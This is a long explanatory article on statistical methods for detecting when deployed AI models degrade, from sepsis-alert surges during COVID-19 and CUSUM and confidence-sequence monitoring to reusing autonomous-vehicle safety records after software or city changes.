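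A stepped-wedge trial can also be too small to show whether a tool helps. *Improving In-person Interpreter Utilization in Complex Care* (2026) tested an AI tool meant to help hospital patients with limited English get an in-person interpreter. The interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.81 to 1.29, so the tool could have made patients moderately less or more likely to get one.

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a Korean trial that measures a more serious outcome. It finished recruiting in March 2026, and its first results are due for submission in 2027. The trial has only four hospitals, so it will be hard to separate the system's effect from changes within individual hospitals.

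## Sepsis alerts in US hospitals when COVID-19 arrived

A trial can compare clinicians with and without an AI tool in the same weeks. Once a hospital uses the tool for every patient, it has no comparison group, and staff can only watch the tool's own record for changes. US hospitals faced this problem in early 2020 with the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic Systems, which warns clinicians about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 that estimates the percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the university's hospital sent an alert at a score of 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6.

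The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported more alerts than they could handle. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the problem to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. Fever had been a sign of bacterial sepsis, but many patients now had fever from a virus.

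### More alerts from fewer patients

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They counted at most one alert per patient per day and aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case:

| Week starting | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Alerts per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
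| Average of the eight weeks before | 10,194 | 921 | 9.0% |
| Day 0 (first case) | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| Day 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| Day 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| Day 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| Day 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |
| Day 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

Wong and colleagues compared the week starting 21 days before the first case with the week starting 21 days after it. The number of patients fell by 35% while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, so alerts per patient more than doubled.

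Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This change explains only part of the rise. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the other 6,634 would have produced 953 alerts a day, or about 14 per 100 patients. The extra 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients who were more seriously ill, from a model that responded differently to COVID-19, or from both.

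Pooling all 14 weeks gives a rate of 11.5% alerts per patient. With about 885,000 patient-days, the binomial interval is only 11.46% to 11.60%, but no single week had a rate between 10.6% and 15.2%. An average over a whole year would have the same problem. If a hospital had 44 weeks at 9% and 8 spring weeks at 22%, with the same number of patients each week, its yearly average would be 11%, which is too high for planning a normal week and half the rate nurses faced in the spring.

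Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so nobody knows how many of the extra alerts were false, although Finlayson and colleagues call them spurious. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, later found sepsis associated with the virus in 28.2% of COVID-positive admissions to five Massachusetts hospitals. Many alerts may therefore have identified patients in danger, although hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial sepsis.

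A jump in alerts is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the model has become worse, because the number of alerts can rise while a larger share of them are correct. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a model flagged 62% of the hospital stays with sepsis and 12.4% of those without it. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays, so there were about six false alerts for every true one. If sepsis became three times as common and the model performed equally well, the share of stays with an alert would rise from 14% to 17%, and the share of alerts that were correct would rise from 15% to 35%.

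### A control chart for weekly alerts

A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, compares each new value with limits based on a stable earlier period. The limits usually lie three standard deviations above and below the earlier average. If weekly values are independent and normally distributed, they exceed the upper limit by chance about once in 741 weeks.

For the sepsis alerts, the eight weeks before the first case averaged 9.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.43 points. The upper limit is 9.03 + 3 × 0.43 = 10.3%. The week starting on day 7 was above it at 10.6%, so a chart would have raised an alarm by day 14, at least a week before Michigan stopped the alerts.

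The binomial formula would have given a standard deviation of only 0.11 points, so five of the eight ordinary weeks would have been outside the limits. The dispersion factor is 16, partly because the same patients stay in hospital for several days. Limits for rates based on large numbers should therefore use the variation between past weeks.

Eight weeks are also too few to measure that variation well. Allowing for this uncertainty would have put the limit at about 11.1% and delayed the alarm by a week. Data from a single hospital would be noisier than data from 24 combined. False alarms become more frequent if neighbouring weeks resemble each other, or if the chart lacks seasonal terms and the baseline comes from a season with little flu.

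### CUSUM and small lasting changes

A control chart looks at each week separately, so it can miss a small rise that lasts for months. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive weeks:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the number of standard deviations by which week t exceeds the baseline average. The allowance k, often 0.5, pulls the sum down in ordinary weeks, and the maximum with 0 prevents a run of good weeks from hiding a later rise. The chart raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit h. In this invented series, k is 0.5 and h is 4:

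| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_t | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| S_t | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.6 |

No week comes near the control chart's limit of 3, but the CUSUM raises an alarm in week 9. With independent, normally distributed values, these settings produce a false alarm about once in 336 weeks, or a 14% chance in any one year. If the rate rises permanently by one standard deviation, the CUSUM detects it in about 8 weeks on average, compared with 44 for the control chart.

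The CUSUM loses its advantage over the control chart when the change is large, but hospitals can run both. A CUSUM started on the day of the first COVID-19 case would have reached 0.3, 3.4 and 17.2 in the first three weeks, so it would have raised an alarm one week after the control chart.

### Looking back for the break

An alarm shows that something has probably changed, but staff also need to know when, so they can look for a cause. The CUSUM gives a rough answer, because S_t is the largest total of x − k up to week t from any starting week. In the invented series, S was last zero in week 3, so the change probably began in week 4.

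A change-point model tests every possible date for the break. For each date, it fits one average to the weeks before and another to the weeks after, then sums the squared deviations from these averages. For the 14 weeks of sepsis alerts, this sum is 400 with no break, 40 with a break just before day 21, and 43 with a break one week earlier. The two dates fit almost equally well because the rate rose over several weeks. A model with a gradual change would describe these data better.

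Choosing the best of 13 possible breaks also makes an apparent change more likely to arise by chance, so the test needs a stricter threshold than a test of one date chosen in advance.

In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding medical interventions*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) used past hospital records to simulate monitoring of a model that predicts nausea after surgery. Their version of a CUSUM chart compares outcomes with predictions starting from each possible date and uses the largest discrepancy. They set the alarm limit to allow a 20% chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020, but the discrepancy had started to grow in May. The likely causes include a change in the hospital's use of anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of surgical patients and the effects of COVID-19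 on their health.

Bayesian change-point monitoring gave a similar result on these records, but in simulations it took hours, compared with seconds for CUSUM. It also assumed a single break, and it often missed the change when the simulated data shifted twice.

### The cost of testing every week

A hospital might run an ordinary significance test each week on all the data so far, instead of using a chart. Suppose nothing has changed and each test has a 5% false-positive rate. After 50 weeks with equal amounts of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 32%, and it approaches 100% as testing continues. If each test used only that week's data, the chance would be 92% after 50 weeks.

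This happens because a 5% test allows a 5% chance of error at one planned look, and each further look gives random variation in the data another chance to cross the threshold. Dividing the 5% by the number of looks controls false alarms, but it makes real changes harder to detect because it ignores how much successive tests overlap.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated the problem with simulated data. They computed an ordinary lower confidence limit, with a permitted error rate of 10%, at up to 100 points in each series of 1,000 observations. At any one point, the limit was wrong at about the permitted rate, but the share of series in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

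### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence solves this problem by computing a new interval after each observation. The chance that *any* of the intervals misses the true rate is at most 5%, so staff can check as often as they like and stop at any time.

One method imagines a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that a model is wrong for 10% of patients. The gambler's money doubles after each error and shrinks by a ninth after each correct result. If the claim is true, the game is fair, because the expected multiplier is

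0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

The mathematician Jean Ville proved that a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the money reaches $20, the hospital can reject the claim, no matter how often it looked. Reaching $20 takes about 67 patients on average if the true error rate is 20%. Playing a similar game against every possible rate gives the confidence sequence, which contains the rates against which the gambler has not yet reached $20.

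The intervals have to be wider than ordinary ones. For normally distributed data, one common version extends at least 3.0 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96.

The betting method assumes that the error rate stays constant. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore use another kind of confidence sequence for a rate that changes, which covers what they call the running risk:

running risk at time t = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_t) / t

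Here r₁ is the expected error for the first patient, r₂ for the second, and so on. The interval remains valid however these rates change, as long as the errors are independent. But it describes the average rate so far, which responds slowly to recent changes. After 40 weeks at 9% and four weeks at 22%, the running average is only 10.2%.

One can detect recent changes faster by starting a new test each week and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. If each test has a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average time to the first false alarm is at least 100 weeks. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another method, which compares a confidence sequence running forward from the start with one running backward from the present, and raises an alarm when the two no longer overlap. This method detects more harmful changes sooner.

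### Two tests for harmful changes

Many changes in a hospital's patients do no harm to a model's accuracy, so an alarm for every change would waste staff time. Podkopaev and Ramdas propose an alarm only when

L_t > U + ε

L_t is the lower end of the confidence sequence for the error rate during deployment, U is an upper limit for the error rate before deployment, and ε is the increase the hospital will tolerate.

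They tried this on software that recognises handwritten digits, using images they had blurred, shifted or marked with zigzags. Only the shifted images consistently raised the error rate enough to trigger an alarm, although people would probably find those the easiest to read. In another test, they changed the mix of simulated cases step by step, and the method for tracking the running risk consistently detected the harm.

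*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for raising alarms sooner and helping to identify their cause. The method ranks each new prediction error among earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a gambler cannot expect to make money by betting on the ranks. Large winnings are therefore evidence of a change. When the mix of patients changes mildly, the method prevents needless alarms by giving more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new patients. A second monitor looks only at the patients' characteristics. If both monitors raise an alarm, the patients have probably become too different from earlier ones. If only the first does, similar patients now have different outcomes, perhaps because of a new microbe.

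In three data sets where the outcomes changed, WATCH raised an alarm after an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. Both had a 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. WATCH's advantage was much smaller when comparing versions of the two methods that allow occasional false alarms, and in one data set there was almost no difference. The alarms also mean different things, because Podkopaev and Ramdas's test detects a rise in the error rate, while WATCH can react to any change in the pattern of errors.

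WATCH might have misclassified the arrival of COVID-19. Both the patients and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis changed. Both monitors would probably have raised an alarm, which WATCH classifies as a change in patients alone. Prinster and colleagues corrected their theory in a later version of the paper. It now requires that new observations do not depend on the order of earlier ones, and autocorrelated hospital data can violate this requirement.

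### Outcomes that arrive late

Both tests require data on whether each prediction was correct, and hospitals often learn this late or not at all. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can process results in delayed batches, but its alarms are then delayed too.

Delay also causes bias if some outcomes are known sooner than others. Suppose 20 of 100 alerts are correct. The hospital confirms all 20 within a week but rules out sepsis in only 40 of the other 80 patients by then. The alerts then appear to be 33% correct (20 of the 60 settled cases), although the true figure is 20%. The latest week will therefore always look better than earlier ones. Waiting the same time for every patient, such as 30 days, removes this bias, but in spring 2020 that would have been too long to help the nurses. A hospital can monitor alert counts and patient mix for early warnings, and measure accuracy once the outcomes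 are complete.

Software can sometimes supply a provisional answer. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review, describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with an imaging tool's predictions. The extracted diagnoses contain errors, so a change in the language model could look like a change in the imaging tool.

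### Treatment that changes the outcome

A sepsis alert is meant to prompt treatment, but successful treatment makes the alert look wrong. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 1,000 patients each have a 40% risk of sepsis without extra treatment. Doctors give them all antibiotics, which prevent half of the cases, so 200 patients develop sepsis instead of 400. The model appears to overstate the risk by a factor of two. If the developer lowered its predictions to match, doctors might stop treating similar patients who would benefit from antibiotics.

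*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that if a model's predicted risks match outcomes equally well before and after deployment, the model is not useful for treatment decisions, because acting on its predictions has not changed outcomes. According to *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023), the usual accuracy measures are also biased unless the analysis accounts for which patients received treatment.

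Feng and colleagues suggest monitoring only untreated patients and comparing those with the same predicted risk. This works if, at a given predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. It can also work when doctors notice danger signs that the model misses, provided the bias this causes stays constant. Suppose that among patients with a predicted risk of 40%, doctors treat the sickest, and 30% of the rest develop sepsis. If that share later rises to 45% and the bias has not changed, the untreated risk for all such patients has also risen by 15 points, although both figures are too low.

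The method has little power if doctors treat nearly everyone at high risk. In simulations where the model deteriorated most for high-risk patients, detection took much longer when doctors relied heavily on its predictions, because few of those patients remained untreated. The chance of detection fell by up to 30% when doctors changed how they chose patients for treatment at the same time as the model deteriorated.

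Hiding alerts for a randomly chosen group would give a clearer answer, much as the hidden checks did in Kenya. But a patient could die if a sepsis warning is withheld, and ethical and regulatory rules can restrict such groups, according to the 2026 review. A hospital might limit the experiment to scores just above the alert threshold, where the benefit of an alert is least certain.

### Monitoring of clinical AI in 2025 and 2026

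*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for monitoring after deployment. The paper describes existing monitoring as often manual and sporadic, and recommends separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for losses in accuracy.

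The FDA has mostly asked for information and made recommendations. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked which measures hospitals and companies use, what triggers a closer evaluation and how they respond when performance declines. It stated that the questions were not guidance. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers monitoring after deployment. MedTech Dive reported that the agency plans to finalize it, and an FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list of lower-priority documents.

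In August 2025, the FDA completed guidance on predetermined change control plans, which let a company get future software updates approved in advance. The guidance is nonbinding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to link each planned update to protocols for testing and monitoring.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Companies might also have to monitor the general-purpose model on which their device runs (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*,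 2026).

That exchange would protect patients only if hospitals could detect failures, and many cannot yet do so reliably. The nonprofit ECRI (2026) surveyed 124 people, mostly safety and quality managers. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35% were unsure whether they had. ECRI's head has urged hospitals to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

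On 3 December 2026, ECRI announced an FDA contract to build a public monitoring tool for AI devices. The agency has authorised more than 1,600 of these devices. ECRI is recruiting hospitals across the country until March 2027 and will analyse 12 months of their data. Combining the data will make rare failures easier to find, but averaging could hide a failure at one site. In 2020 the rise in sepsis alerts was fairly consistent among large hospitals and varied much more among small ones.

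## How much an autonomous vehicle's past record counts after conditions change

The charts that could have caught the rise in sepsis alerts detect a change using data collected after it. A company that updates its self-driving cars' software, or sends the cars to a new city, knows about the change in advance. But it has to decide whether the cars are safe enough before it has much data from the new conditions, so most of its evidence comes from the old ones.

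### No failures in n miles

The worst failures, such as fatal crashes, are so rare that a record often contains none. Dividing zero failures by the miles driven gives a rate of zero, which is probably too optimistic. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, therefore recommend using an upper limit on the failure rate instead.

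If every mile has the same probability p of a failure, independently of the others, the chance of n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p = 3.0 / n

A million miles without a failure gives an upper limit of 3 failures per million miles. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5%. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, because that probability would also depend on what one believed beforehand.

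American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving car would have to drive 3.0 / 0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death to show at this level of confidence that it does no worse. A widely cited RAND Corporation study gives the same figure. Strigini (2021) notes that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

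*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the assumptions that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, attaches to this kind of limit. Each condition must be as common in testing as in real use, the tests must be independent, and someone must notice every failure. A new city violates the first assumption if it has more snow or cyclists. New software is a more basic problem, because a different system drove the old miles.

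### Discounting the old miles

Suppose a car has driven 10 million miles without a failure before a change and 1 million after it. If each old mile counts as a fraction w of a new one, the limit is 3.0 / (1 + 10w) failures per million miles:

| Weight of an old mile | Effective miles | Upper limit per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 million | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 3 million | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1 million | 3.0 |

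The record is the same in each row, so the elevenfold difference comes entirely from w, and the formula doesn't help to choose w. IEC 61508 in effect sets w to 0 after any change. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that the standard accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this too strict, since small changes rarely make a system much less reliable, but they acknowledge that the old evidence's loss of relevance is hard to quantify.

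### When only the mix of conditions changes

The discount can be calculated if the vehicle stays the same and only the mix of conditions changes. Bishop and Povyakalo did this for nuclear reactor shutdown systems, whose tests may not match real emergencies.

Suppose their method is applied to a car that has driven 11 million miles without a failure, 22,000 of them (0.2%) on snow. If the car never fails anywhere else, its failure rate on snow could be as high as 3.0 / 22,000, or 136 per million miles. In a city where 5% of the driving is on snow, that would produce 0.05 × 136 = 6.8 failures per million miles. This limit is 25 times the original 0.27 per million because snow is 25 times as common, so the 11 million miles give the same limit as 440,000 failure-free miles in the new city.

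In general, the limit is 3.0 times the largest value of pᵢ / nᵢ, where pᵢ is condition i's share of future use and nᵢ is the number of clean miles already driven in that condition. One under-tested condition can therefore determine the limit, however long the rest of the record is. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, only 6 of 3,000 tests covered the rarest type of emergency. When that type's share of real use rose from 0.2% to 10.2%, the limit became 40 times as high. With 300 more tests of that type beforehand, it would have become only 2.3 times as high.

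This calculation assumes that the failure rate on snow is the same in both cities. An update can change the failure rate in every condition, so estimating the rate after an update requires a different method.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate that describes an assessor's beliefs before seeing the data. The analysis then gives more weight to the rates that make the observed data more likely. When no failures have been observed, the result depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone could justify a complete distribution for the death rate of a new vehicle.

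Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs from the assessor. It then uses the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the lowest confidence in the claim. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. In their main example, the claim is that the car's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, p = 1.09 per 100 million miles. The assessor is 90% sure (θ = 0.9) that the car's rate is no higher than an engineering goal, ε, 100 times lower than p.

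The least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at ε, the worst rate that the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above p, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be for such a car. After n miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is

C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ ]

Solving for n gives

n = ln[ C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ) ] / (p − ε)

With C = 0.95, the logarithm is 0.747 and n is 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million above. If the assessor is only 10% sure that the car meets the goal, n rises to 476 million miles.

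Fewer miles are needed because the assessor was already 90% confident in the claim before the car had driven at all. Driving 69 million miles raises that confidence to 95%. With these prior beliefs, no amount of driving can support a limit below ε.

A belief that a car is probably 100 times safer than human drivers needs strong support. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this support could come from a simple safety system that stops the car in an emergency and that engineers can verify by conventional means. Bishop and colleagues are more doubtful, because hazards can be hard to detect and we can't know how well a safety monitor works for a particular car without evidence about that car.

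### Carrying a record over to a new version

For a change of city or software, Zhao and colleagues add a belief φ, the probability that the new failure rate is no higher than the old one. The least favourable prior then has three possibilities:

| Prior probability | Old failure rate | New failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| φ + θ − 1 | ε | ε |
| 1 − θ | p | just above p |
| 1 − φ | almost zero | just above p |

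If φ is 1, the last row disappears and every old mile counts fully. But even a small doubt adds many miles to the requirement. After 69 million clean miles before the change, an assessor with φ = 0.99 needs another 19 million after it to be 95% confident in the new version. With φ = 0.8, the assessor needs more than 170 million.

That is more than the 69 million needed to test a car from the beginning, which seems absurd. It happens because the assessor had a strong belief about the old version's safety but only a weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse. Zhao and colleagues do not recommend discarding the old record in such a case, although they see some value in comparing the results with and without it.

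A longer clean record makes the second row of the table less likely but the third more likely. In the third row, the old version was almost perfect and the change ruined it. Without new miles, confidence in the new version can therefore never exceed (φ + θ − 1) / θ, which is 78% for φ = 0.8. After a certain point, more clean miles with the old version reduce that confidence.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, removed this effect by requiring the assessor to hold a stronger belief, that the new version is no worse with probability φ *however safe the old one was*. This is reasonable if, for example, the only change is an additional monitor that can stop the car, because almost every failure of the new version would also have been a failure of the old. It is less reasonable if a different team has rewritten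 the software with generally better methods, because the old version may have been unusually good.

With the stronger belief, additional clean miles never lower confidence. But if φ is greater than θ and there are no new miles, then as the old clean record grows, confidence in the new version approaches but never exceeds φ, the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one.

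### From winter to summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the method to a car that stays in the same city with the same software but moves from winter to summer. They count scenarios (short traffic situations) instead of miles. The claim is that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. For each season, the assessor is 80% sure that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% sure that the failure rate is no higher in summer than in winter.

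They report that 200 clean summer scenarios give a confidence of 0.844 without any winter evidence and 0.899 with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. By their estimate, the 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, so each old winter scenario counts as about 0.12 of a summer one. This weight follows from the beliefs and the amount of evidence, and the assessor never chooses it directly.

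The published confidence levels seem too high. Without winter evidence, one prior that satisfies all the stated beliefs gives

0.8 × 0.9999²⁰⁰ / (0.8 × 0.9999²⁰⁰ + 0.2 × 0.999²⁰⁰) = 0.827

The method's answer must be the lowest confidence that any permitted prior gives, so it cannot be 0.844. With 1,000 winter scenarios, a formula that Salako and colleagues derived for beliefs of this form gives 0.847. The winter record would replace about 160 summer scenarios. Confidence would peak at 0.858 after about 2,200 winter scenarios and then decline. The broader conclusion still holds, since an old scenario is worth a small fraction of a new one and adding more old scenarios eventually stops raising confidence.

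### Records that leave out the type of failure

Another August 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad's *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examines how detailed the record is. They use "fidelity" to mean whether a log records what kind of failure occurred. They do not measure how closely test miles resemble real use, the problem Bishop and Povyakalo addressed.

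In the example, a monitor decides whether to let a planned manoeuvre go ahead or to intervene. It can raise a false alarm or miss a danger, but a log without much detail may record only that it failed. If there are no failures, the lack of detail doesn't affect the conservative result.

In one case, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. To regain 95% confidence in the original claim, an assessor would then need about 10 billion further correct decisions if they ignore the type of failure, but about 10 trillion if they take it into account.

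If the assessor cannot rule out that a safe monitor never makes one of the two mistakes, no number is enough. Under the least favourable prior, a safe monitor never makes the mistake that has just occurred, so one such mistake proves that the monitor is unsafe. An analysis that is conservative about the failure rate can therefore still be too optimistic if it ignores part of the evidence.

Salako and Muhammad also tested the assumption of independence. If the assessor has any doubt about it, confidence at first rises with the number of failure-free decisions but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures may mean only that easy conditions persisted. This is the autocorrelation problem in a record without failures. They add that their results apply only between major changes to the software or its surroundings.

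### Credibility weights in insurance

Insurers have long had to set prices for customers with short records. Their usual solution, credibility theory, works like the partial pooling of Waymo's city crash rates:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × group rate
Z = w / (w + K)

Here w is the amount of exposure in the customer's own record. K is the average variance within customers divided by the variance between them, so a customer's own record counts more if customers differ greatly. For Waymo's injury crashes, K was 89 million miles.

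Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats cities as the customers. The data are 648 Waymo crashes reported to US regulators between June 2025 and April 2026, regardless of fault, over an estimated 116 million miles. The rates are crashes per million miles:

| City | Own rate | Weight Z | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
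| Phoenix | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply that K is about 56 million miles. A city would need that much driving before its own record counted for half of the estimate.

K rests on data from only a handful of cities, as the earlier 89 million did, although coming from data makes it look more objective than φ. The mileage is also doubtful, because Jang split it among the cities according to their shares of all the miles Waymo had driven up to December 2025, which gives Phoenix 40% and Austin 6%. In Waymo's figures for October 2025 to March 2026, the shares were 27% and 11%. With those shares, Phoenix's rate would be about 4.2 and Austin's about 5.9, and most of the apparent difference between cities would disappear. K would then probably be larger, and each city's own record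 would count for less.

Jang's fuller model sets a price in a city with no record by giving more weight to cities with similar streets, population and crash history. The forecast for Boston relies mostly on data from San Francisco, whose similarity to Boston is 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. That forecast is 1.18 crashes per million miles, with an interval of 0.14 to 8.28. After one million miles in Boston, it would fall to 0.55 if there were no crashes and rise to 2.19 if there were three.

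The forecast of 1.18 is far below the observed overall rate of 5.59, probably because the formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. Including the estimated effect for the version that accounts for 99% of the crashes would multiply the forecast by about six.

That estimated effect is hard to interpret because the public data do not include mileage by version. The model puts the main version's crash rate at about 14 times that of the next one, but this gap probably exists mostly because the main version drove most of the miles. Insurers could in principle use credibility theory to measure how well an old version's record predicts a new one's, but they would need the miles and claims for each update.

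The measure of similarity is also unproven. Jang left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Sharing information between cities worked much better than assuming a single rate for all four, but using the similarity measure worked no better than treating all cities as equally alike. Jang calculates that a study would need about twelve cities to have a good chance of detecting an advantage.

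Credibility weights and conservative inference also serve different purposes. An insurer wants a price that is right on average and can correct it the next year. A regulator who approves a dangerous car cannot undo the deaths, so a guaranteed lower limit on confidence is more useful than an estimate that is right on average. A credibility weight that is good enough for setting a price may therefore give the past record too much influence over a safety approval.

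### Who decides that the new version is no worse

Each of these methods relies on a judgement that the old record cannot supply. In the winter example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues base the 90% belief on the share of adverse scenarios, which is 14% in winter and 9% in summer. But they give no rule for turning these shares into 90%, and the same figures could support 70% or 99%.

The comparison also assumes that the car fails more often in the scenarios people call adverse. If it handles rain well but cyclists badly, and cyclists are more common in summer, summer could be more dangerous despite having fewer adverse scenarios. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose basing φ on a measure of how well one set of scenarios matches another. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes such a measure, which gives a range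 instead of a single number because the true mix of conditions is unknown. Using it would make the comparison of conditions more rigorous, but could not show how the car performs in them.

For software, Salako and colleagues suggest basing φ on the history of similar changes. If 2% of comparable bug fixes made systems less reliable, φ should be no higher than 0.98. But the rule for zero failures applies to updates as well as to miles. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of updates make a car less safe, a company would need about 300 comparable updates, none of which made a car less safe. It would also have to know how each update affected safety, which for fatal crashes could take hundreds of millions of miles per update.

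Assessors must therefore justify high values of φ for fatal crashes largely with engineering arguments, simulation and data on more frequent kinds of failure. This evidence can be good, especially for a small change whose effects engineers can trace. But raising φ from 0.8 to 0.99 reduced the new driving required in Zhao and colleagues' example from more than 170 million miles to 19 million, and few assessors could use data to justify choosing one of these values over the other.

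The developer usually has the best evidence about its own software, but it also has the most to gain from a high φ. Salako and colleagues warn that choosing a belief because it gives the most favourable result is unethical and dangerous. A regulator could reduce the temptation to choose a high φ by requiring the developer to state φ and its basis before calculating the result, and to show how the result changes with lower values of φ.

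### The case for counting old miles, and the case against

The main argument for counting old miles is that new ones accumulate slowly. Even Waymo, whose cars drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, would need more than a year at that rate to reach 275 million. If every update reset the count to zero, a company that improved its software each month could never show that its cars were safe, while one that left known faults in place could. Most updates also leave much of the system unchanged, so the old record is still relevant evidence.

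The argument against relying on the past record is that an update can introduce a fault that earlier driving could not have revealed. Suppose an update has a 1% chance of making a car 100 times as dangerous and otherwise changes nothing. The expected failure rate then almost doubles, since 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99. Even a billion miles driven before the update would not reduce that 1% chance, because the fault did not exist then.

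A record of steady improvement does not remove this risk either. Zhao and colleagues point out that failures can decline over the years even though some updates make the system worse. A forecast based on the trend would not reflect a bad update until the next failure. They also warn against using disengagements, when a human driver takes over, as a substitute for crashes. As a car improves, its driver may pay less attention and fail to intervene when necessary, so the count can fall without the car becoming safer.

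New miles are most useful for finding large faults. If the old version had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fault that made it 100 times as dangerous would cause one per million, and 3 million miles without a fatal crash would rule that out with 95% confidence. Ruling out a fault that only doubled the rate would take 150 million such miles. So it is reasonable to rely on old miles for the general level of safety while requiring enough new ones to rule out a very dangerous fault.

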